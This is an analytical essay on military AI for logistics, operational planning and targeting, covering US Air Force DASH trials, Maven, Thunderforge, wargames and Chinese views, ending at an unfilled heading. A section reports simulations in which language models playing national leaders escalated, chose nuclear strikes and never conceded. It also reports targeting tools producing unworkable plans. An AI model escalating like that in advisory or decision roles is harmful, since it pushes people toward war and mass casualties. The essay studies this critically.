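Overestimates of supplies could make a government overconfident. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges* (2026) reports that Robert Mantz, the Pentagon official in charge of technology for supply under attack, wants AI to help a commander judge whether the force has the supplies to start its "next effort". A commander wrongly told that supplies are sufficient might begin an operation that the force cannot sustain. Underestimates could be as dangerous, because a government that wrongly believes its forward bases will run out of fuel in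 a week may feel that it has to fight now or give way.

Faster tools make such errors harder to catch. The four or five people who used to write Transportation Command's daily summary presumably noticed when a number looked odd, but nobody can do that in 15 seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may stop checking information because they assume the system already has, and that AI tools can be wrong while reporting high confidence. If a command has also cut the staff who did the work by hand, it will have trouble returning to the old method when the system fails.

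Reed said that Transportation Command was building a secure, authoritative layer of data but still faced scarce data, flawed synthetic data and a shortage of computing power. Amazon's cloud division, among others, is working on tools that keep running when an enemy jams the satellite link. These measures would leave an enemy with less to gain from attacking the network at the start of a war.

Discovering false data could also cause alarm. Suppose officers find during a crisis that the fuel figures for several bases are wrong. A rival may have planted the errors, a unit may have filed a bad report, or the software may have generated them. If the officers assume sabotage, they may conclude that an attack is imminent. Checking could take days, because the correct figures are in individual units' spreadsheets.

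## What AI has done for operational planning

Supply planners work from a larger plan that sets out which forces will fight, where and when. Military staffs have also begun to use AI to draft that plan. In trials the software has produced drafts in seconds, but there is less evidence that the drafts are good. The same tools often plan both air strikes and ordinary movements.

### From an order to a course of action

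When an American headquarters receives an order, its staff begins with mission analysis, working out what the order demands, which forces and supplies are available and what the enemy might do. The staff then writes several possible plans, called courses of action, plays them through against an imagined enemy and compares the results. The commander chooses one, and the staff turns it into detailed orders.

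Software could help with every step of planning except the commander's choice. For a programme called Thunderforge, the Pentagon asked for tools that summarize large volumes of information, draft plans and orders, play out courses of action automatically and compare their risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*.

Planning speed matters in a crisis because a government cannot carry out a plan its staff has not finished. Leaders who ask for something new, as the Kaiser did in 1914, have to wait for the staff to plan it. A force that has just lost half its airfields also has to wait for a new plan before it can hit back in an organized way.

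### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

American air planners issue one order for each day of flying, which lists every mission with its aircraft, target, radio frequencies and refuelling times. They start work on it 72 hours ahead, a fixed timetable that goes back to the Vietnam War and that an Air Force manual confirmed in 2024. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco went through the cycle stage by stage and estimated how much a decision support system could shorten it.

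| Hours before flying | What planners do | CSET's estimate of what software could do |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into a directive for the air force | No estimate |
| 60 to 36 | Propose targets and rank them | Save time and staff, but no figure |
| 48 to 18 | Choose weapons for each target | Collect the information, but not replace experienced planners |
| 48 to 18 | Assign aircraft, crews and tankers, and put the missions in sequence | Cut 12–18 hours to a few |
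| 18 to 12 | Write and send out the orders | Leave only the time needed for review |
| 0 onwards | Fly the missions and assess the damage | No estimate |

If assigning the aircraft took 3 hours instead of 12 to 18, and writing the orders took 1 hour instead of 6, planners would cut the 72-hour cycle by 14 to 20 hours, to between 52 and 58. If they also halved the 24 hours they spend on targets, it might fall to between 40 and 46. Nobody has built such a system, so these figures are hypothetical and depend on the estimate being right.

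Software could also make late changes easier. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the first aircraft take off. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft from another mission, which disrupts tanker and escort plans. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that had suddenly become urgent. A separate process handles unexpected targets more quickly, but it relies on a few aircraft on call.

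As with supply planning, the time saved would matter little to a government that plans a surprise attack months ahead. Leaders who improvise an attack during a crisis would have less time to change their minds. A state that had just suffered a first strike would have an order that referred to destroyed aircraft and runways, and it could replace that order a day sooner. In Fearon's model, this would raise p_s, the chance of winning after the other side has struck first, and so reduce the first-strike advantage.

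### The DASH trials

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can choose weapons reliably. The US Air Force has tested software on that task. DefenseScoop reports that Air Force planners divide command into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, the job of directing forces during a fight. In 2025 the Air Force held three two-week trials, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), each focused on one decision. Software teams wrote tools in Las Vegas, and air battle managers tried them in simulated combat.

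| Trial | Software teams | Task | Speed | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | 5 | Decide which actions towards an object are possible, allowed and desirable | Crews with software decided seven times faster | Error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 7 | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Software: 10 options in 8 seconds. People: 3 in 16 minutes | About 70% for one tool |
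| DASH 3, September 2025 | 7 | Write a complete course of action | Software: under a minute. People: about 19 minutes | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

In the first trial, crews ran a scenario without the software and then a similar one with it (Henley 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, reports that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did alone. But the crews always used the software second, so practice may explain some of the gain. The Air Force could have checked this by giving half the crews the software first.

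Accounts of the second trial differ on how much faster the software was. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, said it was 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude's figures in the table make it 120 times faster per set of options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that it was 400 times faster per option.

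The accounts also differ on the quality of the plans. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Claude said that some of the plans would not have worked. Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover. Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in checks. According to Ohlund, a single fix would have raised one company's share of valid answers from about 70 percent to more than 90.

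A mistake about clouds is harder to notice than an absurd plan, so someone has to check each option. If an officer needs two minutes per option, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people took to write three options themselves. Checking only the three options that the software ranks highest takes about six minutes, so the time saved depends mostly on how far people trust the ranking. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, and nobody can check that many in a fight.

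AI had its best result in the third trial. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan, for example, an air strike, the protection of a drifting warship, or the rerouting of aircraft whose home base was damaged. Rerouting aircraft is the kind of recovery planning that reduces what an attacker gains from a first strike.

Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the comparison favored the software in several ways. The organizers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' experience. People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company with the best tool had reorganized all the data beforehand so its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

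The third simulation also largely left out weather, the source of Claude's example. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the organizers added some weather effects by hand, such as closed airfields. The 97 percent figure therefore does not show that the software had stopped making the earlier kind of mistake. One participant thought some of the plans were about 80 percent complete and a good place to start, which seems a more useful guide to what a staff would get from them.

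In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a larger trial. A captain said one task took a fifth or a sixth of the 50 minutes to an hour the team had needed a week earlier, though the team had also had a week of practice (Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). In July the Air Force was still analysing the data, but Ohlund said early trends pointed to much faster decisions (Host (2026), *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*).

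### COA-GPT and Thunderforge

The Army is working on a similar tool for ground forces, COA-GPT, which uses generative AI to draft and compare courses of action. Leaders can sketch on a shared map to show the software what they want. Soldiers tried it at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026, during the Army's largest experimental exercise. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the aim as cutting planning "from days or hours to seconds", but includes no test results. Even if the software drafts a plan in seconds, a commander still needs time to explain the mission and read the result.

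The Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a contract to build Thunderforge, planning software for Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the higher headquarters that would direct American forces in a war with China or Russia. The first uses were to include planning campaigns and dividing resources across a whole region. Indo-Pacific Command planned to try the software in Pacific Sentry, a yearly exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*.

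The best-known figure for Thunderforge comes from an advertisement by its seller, Scale AI. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* offers to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". A news summary, *Media Monitor* (2026), attributes the number to independent tests by an unnamed leading defence research organization. It also gives a narrower result, that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster and their work was at least as good as that of control groups.

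A test with control groups would be better evidence than the DASH comparisons, but without the tester's name or the number of teams, the result is only the company's claim. The time saved is also smaller than the advertisement suggests. If mission analysis takes 30 percent of planning time, finishing it 36 percent faster saves about 11 percent of the total, or about eight hours in the earlier example of a 30-day deployment with three days of planning.

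Scale AI also wants its software to run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions, according to the company's description of its work on Thunderforge. This could be the more important change, because staffs rarely have time to play through more than a few options. But the results can only be as good as the simulation. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* warns that without tests designed for military strategy, the Pentagon may make "bad decisions faster".

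### Where planning becomes targeting

Some planning tools come close to selecting targets. In the second DASH trial, the software received a target and chose the weapon. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool intended to suggest targets.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had cut its targeting staff to 20 people, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. But computers, sensors and procedures also improved in the 19 years after the invasion of Iraq, so Maven does not account for the whole reduction. Once a person approves a target, the system passes the firing order to an artillery unit. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, Defense One reports, so staff who once used separate programs now share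 one.

On the first day of the Iran war, Maven helped American forces strike 1,000 or more targets, about three times the daily average for the first 38 days. Since planners normally lock the target list 36 hours ahead, they had probably chosen most of the first day's targets before the war began. The figure is therefore better evidence of how large an opening attack a staff can prepare with such software than of how quickly it can react. A larger opening attack raises p_f, the chance of winning by striking first. It is unknown how many targets the same staff could have prepared without Maven.

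One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, sourced to American officials, that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

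The CSET study describes how a similar mistake can happen without AI. Planners keep target lists in spreadsheets, and someone with an old copy may attack a place that colleagues have since moved to the no-strike list. A shared system would solve that problem, but it would not help if nobody had updated the entry, and it would spread a wrong entry to everyone at once.

### What a rival can tell from outside

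The published total of Maven's users does not separate the people who schedule fuel from those who choose targets. Even if a spy obtained an accurate list of each user's role, it could soon be out of date, because an administrator can give a supply officer access to target lists without moving anyone or buying anything.

Targeting and supply planning may also merge. Under CSET's proposal for resupplying artillery, a supply officer would work from Maven's target list. A foreign hacker who found one of the system's draft ammunition orders could not tell whether anyone meant to send it, because the software would draft such orders in quiet months too.

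Because the Pentagon keeps adding users to the platform, a jump in their number is a poor warning of an attack. Suppose a foreign intelligence service thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an attack this month, and then learns of such a jump. If jumps happen before nine attacks in ten, but also in six ordinary months out of ten, the chance rises only to about 1.5 percent. A sign that also comes before nine attacks in ten, but appears in only one ordinary month in fifty, would raise it to about 31 percent. Movements of tankers, munitions or blood are closer to the second kind of sign.

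A careful analyst would therefore mostly ignore the software and watch the forces. But a worried government that knows Maven helped prepare the opening attack on Iran may assume that every new user is a targeting officer, and American officials could do little to prove otherwise.

### Whether more ready plans make an attack likelier

Ohlund wants computers to prepare a "menu of decisions" for commanders. More options could make a crisis safer, as a workable plan for partial mobilization might have done for the Tsar in 1914. The air tasking cycle can limit leaders as Russia's railway plans did. A president who wants to swap dozens of targets for less provocative ones a day before an attack may find that it is too late. Software that reworks the schedule quickly would make the change possible.

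Fast planning also lets leaders put off a decision. If a strike takes three days to plan, a government that wants the option on Thursday must start planning on Monday. If planning takes a few hours, the government can wait for more information or for a reply from its rival. But the rival then faces a force that could attack at shorter notice, and cannot see that the leaders are using the extra time to think.

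But having more plans to choose from can also make an attack look better than it is. Suppose that every available plan for a strike really has a 50 percent chance of success, and that the staff's estimates miss the true figure at random, typically by about 10 percentage points. The best-looking plan will then seem, on average, to have a 58 percent chance if there are three plans, 65 percent if there are ten, and 79 percent if there are 300. A government willing to attack at 60 percent would usually hold back with three plans and go ahead with ten, although its real chance of success would be the same.

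The effect is smaller if all the estimates share the same mistake, as they might when one program produces them from one set of data, but then they may all be wrong in the same way. A government can protect itself against the random errors by asking a second team, with different tools, to assess the winning plan from scratch. On average, the new estimate would be 50 percent. The second assessment takes time, but far less than software is supposed to save.

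The kinds of options the software offers matter as well as the number. In the first DASH trial, it could recommend rescue or resupply as well as attack, within the rules of engagement. In the second, it had to find a weapon for each target, so it could not recommend doing nothing. A staff that asks only for ways to strike will get hundreds of them and no plan for waiting, dispersing aircraft or reinforcing an ally.

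Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps create the options, from one "on the loop", who makes the final choice from options a computer has recommended and ranked (SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*). Keeping the human on the loop gives more influence to whoever wrote the ranking rules, especially if tired officers tend to accept the computer's top choice. Someone who helped create the options is also more likely to notice that one is missing.

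The DASH results cover speed, quantity and validity, but not whether commanders with more options chose milder ones. Researchers have studied such choices mainly in simulated crises, some with language models as players. The later trials may come a little closer to the question. Ohlund says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) that the Air Force is moving on to ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. If one of those problems allowed the crew to hold fire, the Air Force could compare how often crews did so with and without the software.

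## Experiments and simulated crises

Several teams have run controlled experiments on AI in international crises, with security officials, parliamentarians, members of the public and language models as participants. None of the studies below varied how fast a rival could repair or supply its forces. Most concern machines that launch weapons or make escalation decisions, so they bear on support AI only indirectly.

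### When players did not know a rival's AI

The most relevant study of experienced people is CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which describes two tabletop exercises held in 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. The players did not know that the organizers had scripted Purple to escalate in every round.

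CSIS assigned the players at random to two groups and gave both the same briefing on the crisis and the military balance. One group's intelligence estimate described how far Purple had built AI into its national security system. The other group knew that Purple had such AI, but not how much it had or how it was used.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24, which CSIS had graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. Players who knew about Purple's AI and players who did not know did not differ significantly in average escalation. But those who knew chose the mildest responses ten times, against four times for those who did not. Players who did not know preferred level 3 moves because they wanted to test what Purple could do. These moves made up 60 percent of their choices, against 36 percent in the other group. These differences are only suggestive, since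 each player made three choices and CSIS found no overall effect.

Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, and in the third round it attacked bases in both Orange and Green. Only the responses to this last attack differed significantly. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, to leave Purple a way out. Players who did not know chose a harder conventional response, hoping it would make up for their lack of intelligence. Both groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

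The group without information is in roughly the position of a government that can rarely observe a rival's support AI. The exercises suggest that such a government would not become more aggressive early in a crisis, but might attack more forcefully once fighting had begun. CSIS treats the similar early choices as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. That evidence is weak, because groups of 14 or 15 players can reliably reveal only very large differences, such as a rise from 40 to about 85 percent in the share of players who choose a particular response.

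Both groups also faced a rival that had AI, so the exercises cannot show how players would have treated a rival without it. CSIS wants future games to include that comparison and more players from outside the United States. Players told that a rival uses AI throughout its security system are also unlikely to think of maintenance or logistics.

The players' discussions may be more useful than their scores. They wanted more surveillance of Purple. Some worried that Purple would feel pressured to send forces in response, but the players decided the information was worth the risk. The uninformed group also thought that both states would be safer if each understood the other's AI, which is an argument for disclosing support AI.

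Another set of war games came closer to varying the first-strike advantage. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer recruited officers, officials and academics from around the world and gave some teams a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system. Many teams used it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) reports that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack. A weakness in a rival's network can therefore tempt some players to strike first, which supports the SIPRI researchers' worry about forces that depend on software. But disabling a supply network does not stop the rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons, so the temptation should be much smaller in that case.

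### Threats that a computer would carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version in which he threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. Some participants were told that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether Britain should defy the threat. The table shows how the answers differed when the AI system made the decision instead of Putin.

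| Participants | Expected chance of nuclear use | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 points higher | Strong opposition to defying it rose from 11% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | 39.1% against 38.5%, not statistically significant | Support for defying it about 9 points lower |

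The second experiment used milder wording, because the first had stressed that a computer, not Putin, would decide. The members of parliament read both versions in random order.

These results show that changing only the description of a rival's AI may change how people act. The participants became more cautious, presumably because nobody can persuade a computer to hold its fire. Maintenance software does not remove a human from the decision to attack, so there is little reason to expect the same effect from it. The participants also had no option to strike Russia first.

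Surveys of the public could exaggerate how much a rival's new support software would frighten a government. In the first experiment, the public put the risk of an accidental launch over 13 points higher when a computer was in charge, while the estimates from members of parliament did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which elites and the public almost always responded in the same direction, but they add that other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear questions.

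### Surveys on support and weapons

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) come closest to comparing support AI with weapons AI. In January 2026 they asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These included recommending safe evacuation routes during combat and destroying enemy units without human involvement.

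Respondents supported non-lethal uses more than lethal ones, and their support fell as the human role shrank. Fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country, but respondents distinguished much less between the other uses. If foreign officials think similarly, they may not treat supply software as a separate category.

However, the survey asked what people find appropriate, not what they find threatening. Someone might think it appropriate for a rival to plan its evacuations with AI and still fear that this would make its army faster. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people consider military use a strategic necessity.

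A 2025 Gallup survey fits that reading. It found that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons, while 39 percent supported it. Opinion shifted when the question supposed that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). These respondents seem to have wanted their own side to match a rival's AI. That points towards an arms race more than a first strike, though the survey did not ask about attacking.

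Studies of military personnel mostly examine how they use their own side's software. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 West Point cadets a target to identify, then offered them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were less likely than 702 members of the public to rely too heavily on the algorithm. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. These studies help us judge whether officers would catch the bad plans that software produced in the DASH trials, but not how they would respond to a rival's software.

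### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

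Later studies found the same tendency in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 newer models in which better reasoning did not remove the danger. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion, though the degree of escalation varied widely between models.

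But part of the escalation comes from how researchers set up the games. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Its average escalation score fell by 48 percent when they made its output less random, and by 57 percent when they instead added fewer than 50 words telling it to think about ways to de-escalate. They tested only this model and ran each version ten times. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the models and the human participants both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, as the scenarios developed.

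In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built the most detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

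At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The rules may partly explain this, because the side that escalated further each turn generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Real governments have reasons to avoid nuclear war that the scoring left out.

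The result most relevant to support AI concerns deadlines. Nine games had only a general 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win, though one side won outright in 11 of them. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175, the level for moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900, just short of a final warning before a strategic strike.

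A government whose aircraft are at a temporary peak of readiness also has a deadline, and Payne's results are consistent with the fear that such a government would take larger risks. However, the games with deadlines had different stories and stakes, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from the effects of those differences. The effect also varied by model, and Claude Sonnet 4 escalated about as far with a deadline as without one.

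In one scenario, which resembles a first-strike window, each leader is told that the enemy is preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever strikes first will probably survive, and that hesitation means annihilation. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated.

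But the prompt states that an attack is coming and that going first brings a decisive advantage, both of which real leaders have to judge for themselves. In Ellsberg's terms, the probability of attack is near 100 percent, far above almost any critical risk. Support AI would at most make a government slightly more suspicious, and the scenario doesn't test what happens then.

The models also may not behave like the leaders they play. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne thinks researchers must calibrate models against people before using them to study human decisions.

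These experiments matter more directly for planning software that uses the same kind of model, such as COA-GPT. If the model tends to escalate, the software may offer commanders too many attacks and too few ways to wait. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that a staff could reduce this bias by giving the model a short instruction. Payne's results suggest that testing the software only in scenarios without time pressure would miss some of the bias.

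### A direct test

An experiment on support AI could follow the design of Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys. Officers or officials would read about a crisis with a neighbour that has needed ten days to prepare an attack. In most versions, the neighbour has recently cut this to four days, and these versions would differ only in the reason for the cut and how it became known.

| What changed in the rival's forces | How the participants' government learned of it |
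|---|---|
| AI now predicts breakdowns and routes supplies | The rival announced it |
| AI now predicts breakdowns and routes supplies | Intelligence discovered it |
| AI now chooses targets and assigns weapons | The rival announced it |
| AI now chooses targets and assigns weapons | Intelligence discovered it |
| More mechanics and trucks, but no new AI | The rival announced it |
| Nothing, and preparation still takes ten days | Not applicable |

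Each participant would then choose whether to wait, raise the alert level or strike. They would also estimate the chance that the rival will attack, and their own country's chance of winning if it strikes first and if it is struck first. The difference between the last two estimates is the perceived first-strike advantage. If faster logistics raised that advantage but not support for striking, the causal chain from software to war would have failed at the decision to strike.

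The preparation time should be the same in every version with a change. Otherwise participants might assume that AI in weapons makes the rival stronger, and the researchers could not tell whether participants feared the type of AI or the size of the gain. The version with extra mechanics shows whether the word "AI" itself adds fear.

Suppose that 40 percent of participants would strike in one version and 50 percent in another. To detect that difference, the researchers need enough people in each group:

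n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. Using 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a false difference to 5 percent, and using 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With shares of 0.4 and 0.5, this comes to 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 = 384.2, so each group needs 385 people and the six groups need 2,310 in total.

| Share who would strike | People needed per group |
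|---|---|
| Rises from 40% to 60% | 95 |
| Rises from 40% to 50% | 385 |
| Rises from 5% to 10% | 432 |
| Rises from 2% to 4% | 1,137 |

Researchers could recruit 2,310 members of the public fairly easily, but would struggle to recruit that many officers. Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets and got 236 responses. With those cadets split into two groups of 118, an experiment could reliably detect a rise from 40 percent only if it reached about 58 percent.

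Researchers would need fewer officers if each one read two versions, as the members of parliament did. If 15 percent switched from holding back to striking and 5 percent switched the other way, about 155 officers would be enough to detect the change. Officers who see both versions may guess what the researchers want to know, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that this seldom distorts the results much.

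Pre-emptive wars are so rare that few officers may choose to strike in any version, and the last rows of the table show how quickly the numbers grow when few do. The choice to raise the alert level may be more informative, because more officers would probably make it and an alert can frighten a rival into raising its own.

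## What rival governments and analysts say

No one has yet run such an experiment, so the closest evidence of how a rival sees support AI is what its officials and military writers publish. Most of this material comes from China, and much of it concerns China's own logistics.

### China's own logistics programme

In 2016 Xi Jinping presented flags to the new Joint Logistic Support Force, which supplies, transports and treats troops from every branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. State media marked its tenth anniversary with accounts of its progress. Yu and Wei (2026) report in *我军联勤保障力量构建全域通达精准高效新格局* that the services now share their transport data and that drafting plans for large movements takes markedly less time, though they give no figure. Gao and Yu (2026) describe in *书写新时代联战联保的强军答卷* a truck regiment that keeps loaded heavy vehicles on standby around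 the clock, and an automated warehouse that can release several hundred tons of war stocks with one click.

The standby trucks do not need AI, but they may matter more in a crisis than the planning software, because a neighbour cannot see a regiment loading if it is always loaded. Like the American figures, the Chinese claims concern planning and handling, not how soon supplies reach the troops.

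Smaller units have similar tools. PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, reports in *飞行保障有了“智慧大脑”* (2026) that a fuel truck driver at one army airfield taps "completed" on a handheld terminal. In October 2026, China Military's *PLA Joint Logistic Support Force Conducts Comprehensive Field Training* (2026) named "intelligent technologies and unmanned equipment" as a highlight of a joint exercise.

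Chinese officials explain these efforts much as American ones do. PLA Daily's *让保障精准对接作战需求* (2026) argues that forces now fight faster and further apart, so the old ways of supporting them no longer suffice. In July 2026, Xi told the Politburo to build an "intelligent military system" and improve combat readiness (Varma 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms", 2026) cautions that a technical lead does not turn into fighting power by itself.

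Official newspapers aim to encourage troops and please superiors, so these accounts are better evidence of what China's leaders want than of what the software does. Purchasing records are less prone to this bias. CSET compared American and Chinese military AI purchases from April to November 2020 in seven categories, including predictive maintenance and logistics. The PLA bought command systems and automated targeting software least often. Its most promising uses of AI, like the Pentagon's, seemed to be back-office tasks such as intelligence analysis and predictive maintenance.

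A later study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), gives a different impression. It examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA wanted, among many other things, decision support systems to speed up its decisions. But the study covered only command, intelligence and targeting, so it doesn't show that the PLA has lost interest in logistics.

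### Supply lines as targets

Chinese interest in American supply lines is easier to find in American writing than in Chinese statements. Gary Roughead, a former head of the US Navy, told a congressional committee in 2020 that a Chinese admiral had called American logistics ships a primary target because sinking them would cut off the fighting ships' supplies. EurAsian Times' *China Can ‘Cripple’ The US Navy In Western Pacific* recounts the testimony. The account is plausible, but it rests on one American's memory of a conversation.

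The remaining evidence is inference by outside analysts. According to an analysis in 19FortyFive, attacks on supply ships, tankers and transport aircraft would suit the Chinese doctrine of "systems-destruction warfare", in which commanders try to find and break whatever holds an enemy force together. A US Army publication, *China Accelerates Modernization* (2025), lists the vulnerability of logistics among the lessons the PLA has drawn from Russia's war in Ukraine. According to a 2024 article from the US National Defense University Press, Chinese missiles could destroy fuel and munitions depots on Guam and hit supply ships under way, but the inefficient precautions American forces would then have to take would probably do them more harm.

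American analysts look at China's supplies in the same way. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the PRC Military Fuel System* (2026) concludes that China's military depends on imported oil and coastal refineries, and that attacks on a few hubs could make the whole fuel system fail.

If planners on both sides think this way, each has something to gain by attacking the other's logistics first. A rival might therefore watch American logistics software closely because it sees the software as a target, even if it does not fear what the software does.

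### What silence can show

In October 2026, China Military Online published *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, a survey of foreign military AI by two researchers at the PLA's National Defence University. It covers intelligence, command decisions, strikes and damage assessment. It describes the American DASH trials and mentions Maven as a command platform, but omits predictive maintenance and the applications used to move American cargo.

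Suppose that such a survey would discuss logistics software 40 percent of the time if the PLA feared it, and 10 percent of the time if it did not. An analyst who was 50 percent confident that the PLA feared it should lower that to 40 percent after reading one survey that leaves it out. The real effect is probably smaller, since this survey was about command and even an author worried about logistics software might have left it out. Ten surveys that left it out would be much stronger evidence, but only if they were written independently, which is hard to assume of the official press.

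Chinese officers may have stayed silent because they do not know how widely American forces use the software, because they do not want to reveal a concern, or because the software strikes them as ordinary, since their own press presents the same tools as progress. According to Mishra and colleagues, the United States has used AI to plan military transport since the early 1990s, when its forces adopted the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool.

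The survey, in a Chinese military publication, did present one planning tool as a threat, warning readers to be wary of Japan's attempt to give its forces an "AI staff officer". Japan's defence procurement agency hired Fujitsu in March 2026 to develop software in which several AI agents work out conclusions for a commander. The budget is about 100 million yen, less than a million dollars, and Japan plans to finish by 2028.

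However, the same article describes more advanced planning software in Ukraine and the United States without any such warning. Ukraine's Marichka system, for example, compares the two sides' forces, estimates losses and draws several courses of action on a map. The alarm probably has more to do with Japan than with the software. Whether a government sees a planning tool as threatening may depend on its existing view of the rival using it.

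### Russia and India

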